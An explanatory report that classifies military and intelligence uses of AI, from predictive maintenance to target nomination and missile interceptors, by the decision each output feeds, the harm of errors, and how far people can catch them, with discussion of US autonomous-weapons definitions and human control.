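# Classifying military and intelligence uses of AI by consequence of error and human control

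## What is being classified, and the four questions

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from sorting maintenance records to selecting targets. An error can be as minor as a spare-parts forecast that could waste a mechanic's afternoon, or as serious as a target list that could get civilians killed. Anyone who sets rules for military AI needs a way to tell such cases apart beforehand. One way is to ask what harm an error would cause and whether people can catch it in time.

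Much of the public argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, but these are only part of the field. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis as military uses of AI in its *Frequently asked questions*. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, identifies 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or engages a target. Many of the tools for these tasks are decision support systems, software whose output informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes.

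This report classifies uses of AI, where a use is one system doing one task for one decision in a stated setting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about "military AI" should name particular systems, because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. It also concedes that a system on its own rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of its use usually matter more. That is a good reason to include the decision and the setting in the definition of a use.

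### Six uses

Predictive maintenance is the clearest case. Software uses sensor data and repair logs to estimate which part will fail soon, and a maintenance crew decides whether to remove it. The United States Air Force has one such tool, called PANDA. But Wood and colleagues point out that when an aircraft is lost to a catastrophic failure, its data is often lost too, so the software may have the least data on the worst failures.

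Translations of intercepted speech go to an analyst. Primer markets a system that it says removes music and interference from intercepted audio, translates the Russian speech into English and summarises it. Local dialect is an obvious weak point, because software with little training on how people in a region talk can classify a harmless local expression as suspicious.

A surveillance watchlist tool scores and ranks everyone in an intelligence database, and an official uses the ranking to decide whom to watch. The inputs could be call records, social media connections and changes of address.

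A tool that drafts attack options proposes ways to strike a target that somebody has already chosen. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, describes a command system that Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually deploying. The system matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options.

A tool that nominates targets is used one step earlier, to help choose whom or what to attack. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender, which scores individuals as possible threats, and Gospel, which looks for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so some details may be wrong. Israel says a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action.

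The last of the six is an automatic missile interceptor, usually a gun on a warship that detects an incoming missile and shoots it down. GC REAIM counts more than 40 states that have deployed such weapons since the 1980s. Schraagen points out in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that two of them, the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, are completely automatic and need no AI. They still meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Leaving them out would be odd, because shooting down an airliner by mistake is the same disaster whether the gun runs on machine learning or hand-written rules.

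### Why one set of rules does not fit

If a defence ministry required a named person to approve every AI output before it took effect, the rule would add little to predictive maintenance, because a crew has to do the work anyway. It would defeat the purpose of the missile interceptor, because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes, an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene. The rule would be too lax for target nomination, because a single click would satisfy it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that a person who launches an attack solely on the basis of a system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp".

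A different rule might require evidence of accuracy under realistic conditions. That suits weapons with narrow autonomy, where Wood and colleagues think most of the worries concern reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. But the evidence can be thin. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, is advertised as trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because developers probably choose stills carefully. Still, a large number of frames does not by itself show that a missile will recognise a tank.

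A test of a target nomination tool has to cover the person and the software together, not just the software's accuracy, because the way the screen presents a recommendation can sway the person reading it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence points against it.

Grand-Clément gives reasons to doubt that a ministry can safely put strict rules on weapons and exempt everything else. Earlier tasks affect later ones, and decision makers may find AI in the earlier tasks less controversial partly because it is less visible there. For example, a translated intercept can be the reason a building ends up on a target list. The ICRC wants states to extend legal reviews beyond weapons to decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons, enable cyber operations or form part of detention operations. A target nomination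 tool would clearly need such a review, while a stand-alone maintenance forecast normally would not.

### One model, several rows

A table with one row per use can list the same model several times. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, explains that this has become common because users can customise foundation models for many jobs. These general-purpose models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn broad patterns from their training data. Researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, for example, used Meta's Llama as the base for ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing intelligence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate battle simulations.

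A single language model might summarise repair logs, translate intercepts and draft attack options, and misread an ambiguous phrase at the same rate in all three jobs. A mechanic sees the mistake in a repair log by looking at the part, but an analyst reading a translated Russian intercept may speak no Russian and have only the English to work from. Wood and colleagues argue that intelligence tools and target nomination tools can likewise make the same mistakes and be equally inaccurate, and that the scale of the problem differs only because their outputs are used for different purposes.

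The watchlist is an even clearer example. A score built from phone metadata and changes of address could lead to someone being placed under surveillance or, with the same software, nominated for attack.

One product can also cover several uses. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines image recognition, text analysis, automatic alerts and a question-and-answer interface, and approving the product as a whole would not show which of these contributes to a strike. Classifying by use requires more paperwork, and someone has to notice when a use changes. For example, if an intelligence office starts forwarding its translated summaries to a targeting team, that is a new use even though nobody has installed anything.

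### The four questions

Four questions separate one use from another:

1. Which decision does the output feed?
2. Who suffers harm if the output is wrong and someone acts on it, or if the error leads someone not to act?
3. How would the task get done without the AI: by people, by conventional software, or not at all?
4. How far can a person notice an error and correct it before the harm occurs?

Together, the answers to the four questions place a use in a risk class, which determines the tests, approvals or limits that apply to it. Published schemes differ in the number of classes and the boundaries between them.

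Fewer questions could miss some serious harms. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, uses two dimensions: whether the system takes a direct part in lethal force, and how much decision-making authority people hand over to it. These are a sensible starting point, and they identify the lethal, highly autonomous weapon as the hardest case. But the surveillance watchlist scores low on both dimensions, since it kills nobody and an official makes the choice. A person wrongly on the list may live under surveillance for years, unable to object because they never learn of it. Asking who bears the harm and who could notice the error reveals this problem.

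The question about doing without AI is included so that a tool is judged against the real alternative. A translation system that misses one warning in ten looks poor compared with a fluent linguist who has time to listen, but rather good if nobody would otherwise listen to the recording.

### Risk and the two kinds of error

Risk combines likelihood, which is how often a harmful error occurs, with severity, which is how bad one such error is. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If *p* is the chance that an output leads to harm and *s* is the size of that harm, then *p* × *s* is the average harm per output. Suppose a maintenance tool errs once in 100 outputs and each error causes 1 unit of harm, while an interceptor errs once in 100,000 engagements and each error causes 1,000 units. The average harm is 0.01 units in both cases. Few people would want the same rules for both, so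 it helps to consider severity separately as well as in the product.

An error is either a false positive, where the system flags something the user is not looking for, or a false negative, where it misses something the user is looking for.

| Use | Decision the output feeds | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Whether to replace a part | A crew removes a sound part | A worn part stays in service and fails |
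| Translation of intercepts | What an analyst reports | A harmless phrase reads as a threat | A real warning goes no further |
| Surveillance watchlist | Whom to watch | A service watches someone of no interest | A real suspect stays off the list |
| Attack options | How to strike | An unsuitable option reaches the commander | A less harmful option never appears |
| Target nomination | Whom or what to strike | A civilian or a home goes forward as a target | A military target escapes notice |
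| Missile interceptor | Whether to fire now | The gun fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft | The missile hits the ship |

The terms fit the attack-option tool only loosely, because it composes proposals and does not detect anything. For the other tools, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the watchlist flags people at a lower score, it will miss fewer suspects but flag more people of no interest, and a higher score has the reverse effect. Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse, and the table suggests that this varies a good deal. A maintenance officer would normally accept many needless inspections to avoid one crash, but an officer who approves strikes has no such minor error to accept, because a false positive means a civilian is killed.

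### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever technology an attacker uses. Three of its principles matter most for AI. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm.

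These legal duties fall on the people who use a system, not on the system itself, as the ICRC states in its submission. A commander may therefore use a computerised estimate of civilian casualties when judging proportionality, and many armed forces already have tools to assist such decisions, but the commander must still make the judgement. Target nomination and attack options directly affect this judgement, and translation and watchlists affect it when their output later supports an attack.

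### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels describe a person's role in an automated action. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans *out of the loop*, the system acts by itself, and no one supervises it or can step in.

The labels are useful, but they describe an arrangement and do not measure how well it works. An officer with ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen is in the loop, and so is one with a day, the original imagery and a lawyer to consult. *Beyond Killer Robots* warns that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful in practice. The labels also do not rank reliably from safe to dangerous. When the German firm Helsing let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in a test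 against a piloted one, a human on board supervised from on the loop. That person arguably had more control than an analyst in the loop who approves a queue of targets without looking at the evidence.

A weapon's classification can also change during a mission. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones offers a module that lets a drone complete its attack after losing contact with the operator, so a mission may begin under direct human control and end with nobody able to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum, and that there is no accepted benchmark for when a weapon counts as fully autonomous. Control over an attack is also rarely exercised by one person at one moment. Schraagen cites work by Merel Ekelhof showing that several people exercise control at different points in the targeting process, some before anyone activates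 the weapon. The crew of a warship, for example, may have no say over a particular burst of fire but still have decided when to switch the interceptor on.

A usable requirement for human control therefore has to be more specific than a label. Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *Benchmark III*, report a proposal by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic that it should state why human engagement is needed, what kind, and at what stage. Requiring "a human in the loop" for target nomination leaves all three unspecified. A more specific rule would require an analyst to compare each nominated building with recent imagery, before a commander validates it as a target, to confirm that it is a military objective. This rule states the purpose, kind and stage of engagement, and an inspector could check whether the analyst had followed it.

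## The decision supported: from advice to the direction of force

It is easier to identify which decision an output supports if the work behind that decision is divided into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. A radar that sweeps the sky by itself but leaves the crew to interpret the screen is highly automatic at the first stage and hardly at all at the others.

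A single scale of autonomy would hide some important differences. One missile steers itself to a target the pilot picked, while a target nomination tool proposes targets that a pilot attacks by hand. Both are partly automatic, so both would fall somewhere in the middle of the scale. But the missile automates the last stage, and it typically fails by missing a well-chosen target. The nomination tool automates the analysis and part of the selection, and its errors can send an accurate bomb to the wrong house.

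Software can take over the third stage by degrees. It might list several options, recommend one, act unless somebody objects in time, or act without asking. In their usual form, the six recurring uses look like this:

| Use | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Sensors and repair logs | Software estimates which part will fail | Crew decides, often from a recommendation | Crew changes the part |
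| Translation of intercepts | Receivers, with software cleaning up the audio | Software translates and summarises | Analyst decides what to report | Analyst writes the report |
| Surveillance watchlist | Intelligence databases | Software scores and ranks people | Official picks whom to watch | Surveillance team watches them |
| Attack options | Data on the target and available weapons | Software matches weapons to the target | Software proposes, commander chooses | Unit attacks |
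| Target nomination | Images, phone data and other intelligence | Software looks for likely targets | Software proposes, officers approve | Aircrew or gunners attack |
| Missile interceptor | Radar | Software identifies the threat | Software decides to fire | Gun fires |

Only the interceptor is automatic at every stage. In both predictive maintenance and target nomination, software produces a score from data, and people decide and act. The stages show how much of the work a machine does but not what is at stake, so a classifier also has to identify the decision that the output supports.

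### Following one image label to a strike

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published military doctrines into a targeting cycle with four phases. Commanders set the overall goals; staff identify targets and choose the means of attack; a unit carries out the mission; and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and repeat. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision support can be used in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

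Suppose a drone photographs a farmyard and an image-recognition model labels a vehicle there as a rocket launcher. An imagery analyst who opens the picture may know that farms in this district keep irrigation rigs with long tubes, or notice that the photograph is two days old. She can add this context only if she opens the picture before forwarding the label.

A second analyst then compares the label with other reports, such as an intercepted phone call about rockets, and judges whether they support each other. The label and the call are not independent evidence if a colleague went looking for the call only because of the label and interpreted an ambiguous phrase with the label in mind. The analyst also has to pass on how uncertain the label was, since a score of 80% can easily become the word "launcher" in a one-line summary. Blanchard and Bruun suggest making particular people responsible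 for weighing AI outputs and communicating them properly in intelligence assessments.

At the nomination step, a targeting officer puts the vehicle on a list. The officer is now claiming more than the label did, namely that the vehicle is a military objective and that attacking it would serve the operation. Software can do much of this step too. Blanchard and Bruun describe tools that flag a person as a potential target because data on the person's daily behaviour correlates with that of existing suspects.

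The commander who approves the attack must also judge whether it is proportionate, given the risk to the people in the farmhouse. A lawyer may advise. But a commander who has only the target file, without the original image, cannot easily question whether the vehicle is a launcher.

The pilot or drone operator adds current information about the target and can call off the attack if, for example, the vehicle has left or a family has arrived. This information can also depend on software. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target is at a given place. After the strike, an analyst assesses the damage, and AI can assist with this too. If the image model that mistook the vehicle for a launcher also examines the wreckage, it could repeat the error and classify the wreckage as a destroyed launcher.

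Five people have now handled the label, and how much protection they provide depends on what each of them could see. If *n* reviewers work independently and each catches a share *c* of false labels, the share that gets through is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Three reviewers who each catch half would let through one false label in eight. But if the second and third read only the first one's conclusion, they catch nothing, and half of the false labels get through. A useful trace therefore records the evidence each person had as well as their signature.

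The same method works for any tool. It starts with the output and traces who receives it and what they do with it, until someone makes a decision with an effect outside the office, such as a crew replacing a part, a service watching a person, or a unit attacking a building. If the output follows more than one path, each path is a separate use.

A US civilian department has written a similar idea into policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, whose rules also cover its intelligence elements, now treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. The policy also classes translation as a support function, so using AI to translate does not count as relying solely on AI. That is reasonable if an officer has other evidence, but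 when the whole case against someone is one translated message, the translation is effectively the basis for the decision, and a trace of the decision would show this.

### When an output goes to a new decision

Suppose the image model is first used to count military vehicles on a supply road, so that planners can estimate the traffic. Of 1,000 vehicles, 200 are military. The model labels 200 vehicles as military, but 30 of these are civilian lorries, and it misses 30 military vehicles. The errors cancel, so the planners get the right total. If somebody then forwards the same labels to a targeting team, the team receives a list on which 15% of the vehicles are civilian.

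The software is as accurate as before, but all four answers have changed. Its output now feeds a decision to attack, and an error harms lorry drivers instead of leaving planners with a poor estimate. The alternative is now a trained analyst identifying each vehicle instead of a roadside observer counting them. An error can no longer be corrected the following week, because a strike is irreversible. Keeping the old risk class would mean applying tests designed for totals to a tool that now picks out individual vehicles.

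A new recipient is the easiest change to spot. A use can also change through habit, for instance when officials who once read the file behind each watchlist score begin acting on every score above 90. It can also change when an engineer connects two systems. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that link decision support to real-time fire control, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically for its user. The recommendation might look the same on the screen, but it is now much closer to causing a weapon to fire.

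*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that developers record every autonomous capability in a system and its intended uses, and update the record whenever those uses change. Its worked example is facial recognition, which can identify friendly soldiers, survey possible threats or find people to attack.

A record like that helps only if someone keeps monitoring how the tool is used. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the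 projects were at an early stage, but people could put an unmonitored tool to a new use without anyone reclassifying it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects a similar problem at Homeland Security, where a new policy encourages offices to share AI models. He warns in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that one office will adopt a model that another built and reviewed for a different mission.

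### How the definitions draw the line

Weapons that direct force themselves are at the far end of the range. The main US policy on them is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

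The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new version still defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" makes little difference here. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

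A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still do much by itself, including tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting the operator to them, timing the shot and homing in. The classification depends on who selects the target, and the directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

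Under these definitions, a homing missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can steer it after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for enemy radars and attacks the ones it finds. The operator chooses a type of target but not the individual radar, so the Harpy is arguably autonomous.

The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, while the second depends on how people intend to use it. A weapon that can select targets itself, but which its owners intend to use only against targets that people have selected, seems to meet both. For some missiles, the category also depends on tactics. A missile that locks on to a target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous provided the crew's procedures maximise the probability that its seeker will find only the targets they selected. The same missile might count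 as autonomous if a crew fired it into crowded airspace.

The directive also leaves out mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. As a result, it covers decision-support software that highlights possible targets for a gunner if the software is part of the gun, but not similar software on a staff officer's computer, even though that software's output may lead to many more attacks.

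In its 2021 position, quoted by Conn and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a shorter definition: autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition doesn't depend on the owner's intentions or the size of a target group and, like the longer one, doesn't mention AI. It could also cover landmines, and Blanchard and Bruun note that people sometimes classify mines as autonomous weapons.

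### Where the US definitions fail

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) argues that the American categories are basically usable but need updating. One weakness concerns the specific target group, because the definition sets no limit on how long a group stays "specific" or how far its members may spread. Suppose aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander did choose those tanks, but at 40 kilometres an hour a tank could be 13 kilometres away, and the drones would have to judge which tanks are the right ones. If they get it wrong, it is also unclear whether the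 commander who approved the original target is responsible.

Another problem is that policy alone can keep a weapon capable of autonomous attack in the semi-autonomous category. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator *on* the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. On that account, the drones are semi-autonomous in practice, but a change of orders could make them autonomous without any change to the drones themselves.

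Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether a weapon operated autonomously or under human control. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone pursuing convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes.

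The third weakness matters most for classifying decision support. Scale AI, an American company that sells AI to the military, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. The Just Security article points out that it is unclear where such a system would fit, because the directive's categories describe weapons. For example, an AI agent might choose a target, pick a drone and send it the coordinates. The drone attacks only the target it received, so judged by itself it looks much like a semi-autonomous weapon. But no human operator selected the target, as one would for a semi-autonomous weapon, and an inspector who examined only the drone would not notice this.

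The article recommends clearer limits on target groups and clearer categories for AI outside the weapon. These would help, but a difficulty would remain, which Blanchard and Bruun illustrate with the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the distinction may have to depend on the particular use. A classifier would then need to enter the Patriot once for each mode.

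### Advice and force compared

Until recently, diplomats mostly discussed autonomous weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published Blanchard and Bruun's work, says the discussion has broadened since 2023, as reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew attention to decision-support systems. These systems differ from autonomous weapons in several ways that affect how a ministry should control them.

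An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore tend to restrict the machine, for example by limiting its target types, area and operating time, or by providing a switch to stop it. Blanchard and Bruun argue that safeguards for decision support have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

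**The time between output and effect** may be a fraction of a second for an autonomous weapon, though the last human decision could have come hours earlier, when someone launched it. When a system gives advice, a person has time to act before the effect, from minutes in a fast-moving battle to weeks in a planned campaign. But armed forces buy these tools largely to shorten that time. Faster decisions allow more attacks in quick succession, and an attack may go ahead before anyone discovers that civilians are present.

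The user of an autonomous weapon has to check the circumstances before activating it and then rely on them staying the same. This is fairly safe at sea with little traffic, but much less so over several hours in a town. A person who receives advice can compare it with other evidence right up to the attack. However, decision-support tools filter and simplify information, so the tool may also have chosen the evidence that the person sees. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output too readily, further weakens the check. The discussion of human control covers how people review machine advice in practice.

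Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The requirement clearly covers autonomous weapons, but its application to decision support is less certain. The Red Cross argues that software built into a weapon is part of a "means" of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use weapons amounts to a "method". Blanchard and Bruun note that states have yet to address the question systematically. The legal judgement about an attack also comes at a different point. The user of an autonomous weapon judges distinction and proportionality before activating it, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The worry with decision support is that the user adopts the machine's judgement without making their own.

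People remain responsible for an attack whether they use a decision-support tool or an autonomous weapon. With an autonomous weapon, it is hard to say which people are responsible, because designers, testers, commanders and operators have all shaped its behaviour. When a tool only supports the decision, investigators can identify the person who approved the attack. But if that person cannot explain why the tool recommended the target, investigators still lack an explanation, and the approver may take the blame for an error that began several steps earlier.

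Advice is better on most of these points, provided that the person receiving it has time and independent evidence. Blanchard and Bruun warn that without these, a decision support system can become a de facto autonomous weapon whose operator passively approves whatever it recommends. They cite Israel's Gospel as a system at risk of this because it is reportedly designed to produce recommendations in rapid cycles, with little to slow the path from recommendation to attack.

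### Is the line sound?

US officials defend the line between advice and force by pointing to the person who decides. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This view has merit because an advisory tool causes harm only if both its output and the person's judgement of it are wrong. A person can also refuse for reasons that no model accounts for. Commanders have always relied on staff who rank targets and leave things out of briefings, and those staff are not classed as weapons.

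The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 an operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That claim is stronger than the directive's text, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and explicitly covers weapons that need no further input from an operator.

Critics reply that software may have settled much of the matter before a person decides. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a tool for prioritising targets affects which potential targets its user sees and focuses on. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes agency as distributed across many people, places and networked systems, so looking only at the final approval misses most of it. Conn and colleagues add that a decision support system could greatly increase civilian deaths and still escape rules on autonomous weapons,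 because a human remains formally in charge. In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including in decision support, until rules and safeguards exist.

The comparison with human staff is a fair challenge to the critics, but it has limits. A commander can ask a staff officer why a building is on the target list and which others were almost included. Software may give no useful answer, and it can process far more candidates than any staff could discuss.

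Omissions are also much harder to notice than ranking errors. A commander who sees a doubtful building at the top of a list can ask for the image and strike the building off. Suppose, though, that the tool examines 5,000 buildings and presents 50. People decide about the 50, while the software's filtering in effect settles the other 4,950, usually to the benefit of the people living there. The dangerous omissions concern the 50 presented, such as a report that a family has moved in or a way to attack that would cause less damage. The person deciding has no sign that this information is missing. The line is therefore more convincing for a tool that nominates targets and shows its evidence than for one that summarises the evidence about them, even though summarising sounds more harmless.

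### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The document is not public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

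The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. It acknowledges the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future, so the statement does not flatly contradict the doctrine. The assurance is also narrower than it may appear. A statement about "AI technologies" need not cover an automatic gun like the Phalanx, which works without AI. And a nomination tool identifies targets for engagement,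 which is very close to target selection as Directive 3000.09 defines it. The official's statement can still be true of such a tool, but only because a person approves the target afterwards, so the assurance depends on how much that approval involves.

"AI initiates actions" is just as vague. The action might be to turn a drone's camera towards a suspicious vehicle, which belongs to the first of the four stages, or to alert an artillery unit, or to fire. A person could monitor all three from the same screen. That person can turn the camera back if it turns the wrong way, but a shell fired by mistake may land before anyone notices the error.

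## What an error does: severity, likelihood and reversibility

The harm that errors do depends on more than their severity and likelihood. Four other things matter as well:

- the number of decisions the output feeds;
- reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo the effect, and how long they have to do it;
- the time until somebody discovers the error;
- independence, which is whether errors occur separately or every copy of the system makes the same one.

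A more accurate system can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. Suppose a targeting office nominates 100 targets a month by hand and gets 10% of them wrong. With software, it gets only 5% wrong but nominates 1,000, so the number of wrong targets rises from 10 to 50 a month. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) similarly dispute the claim that AI saves civilians through precision, arguing that precision does not help if volume and speed remove the time people need to catch mistakes.

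An error also does more harm the longer it goes undiscovered. If a watchlist tool wrongly adds five people a week, about 20 innocent people will be under surveillance by the time of a monthly audit, and 260 by the time of a yearly one. An error may become irreversible before anyone finds it. A crew can replace a worn part while the aircraft is in the hangar, but not after the engine has failed in flight.

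| Use | Can anyone undo the effect? | When an error would normally come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Yes, until a missed part fails | At an inspection, or at the failure |
| Translation of intercepts | Yes, until someone acts on the report | When another linguist hears the recording, if one ever does |
| Surveillance watchlist | Partly, because the service keeps what it has learned | Perhaps never |
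| Attack options | Only before the attack | After the attack, or never if a better option was missing |
| Target nomination | Only before the attack | After the attack, if anyone investigates |
| Missile interceptor | Not once the gun has fired | Within seconds if a missile gets through, possibly later if the gun hit an aircraft |

### Scattered mistakes and shared faults

Suppose a force labels 1,000 vehicles a night and on average 1% of the labels are wrong. If many analysts label the vehicles and their errors are independent, a typical night has about 10 wrong labels. The number will usually be between 4 and 16, and it will exceed 20 on fewer than one night in 500.

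Now suppose one model does all the labelling. It makes no mistakes for 99 nights, but on the hundredth, fresh snow changes how every vehicle looks and all 1,000 labels are wrong. The average is still 10 errors a night. But an officer who can arrange checks for 10 errors cannot handle 1,000 at once, and after months without a mistake may not be looking for any.

Testing is also much less likely to reveal the shared fault. A 60-night trial would turn up about 600 scattered mistakes, enough to measure their rate quite well. With the shared fault, the same trial has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of including no snowy night, in which case the testers would report no mistakes.

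A second opinion loses its value when it comes from a copy of the same model. Two people who each err independently 1% of the time will both be wrong in one case in 10,000. Two copies of a model with the same error rate will make the same mistakes, so both will be wrong in one case in 100.

In most real systems, errors are partly correlated. If *n* is the number of labels, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). For 1,000 labels and a 1% error rate, that is about 3 with no correlation and 99 with complete correlation. A correlation of only 0.1 gives 32, so even a modest shared weakness means many more errors on a bad night.

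The comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of software, because human analysts share training, doctrine and rumours, so their mistakes are not fully independent either. A shared software fault can also be easier to repair, since engineers who find it can correct every copy, while retraining a large staff takes a long time. But an enemy may find the fault first and exploit it in every copy.

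A fault can also spread from one tool to others. *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) describes an intelligence system that classifies ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. The classification appears on shared dashboards, and several levels of command start to treat it as credible. The argument is theoretical and the paper presents no data, but the mechanism is plausible because several headquarters reading the same dashboard can look like separate sources that agree.

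### How sure to be before acting

The losses from false positives and false negatives determine how sure someone should be before acting. Let *p* now be the probability that a person or object is what the system is meant to detect. C_FP is the loss from a false positive, and C_FN is the loss from a false negative. For simplicity, correct decisions carry no loss.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

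(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. Attacking then does less expected harm than holding fire only if the probability that the target is a fighter is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the officer is only 80% sure, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from attacking and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from holding fire.

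Suppose a warship wastes ammunition worth 1 unit if it shoots at a bird or a decoy, and loses 99 units if a missile hits it. The threshold for firing is then a probability of 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01 that the object is a missile. If the probability is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.95 from firing and 4.95 from holding fire.

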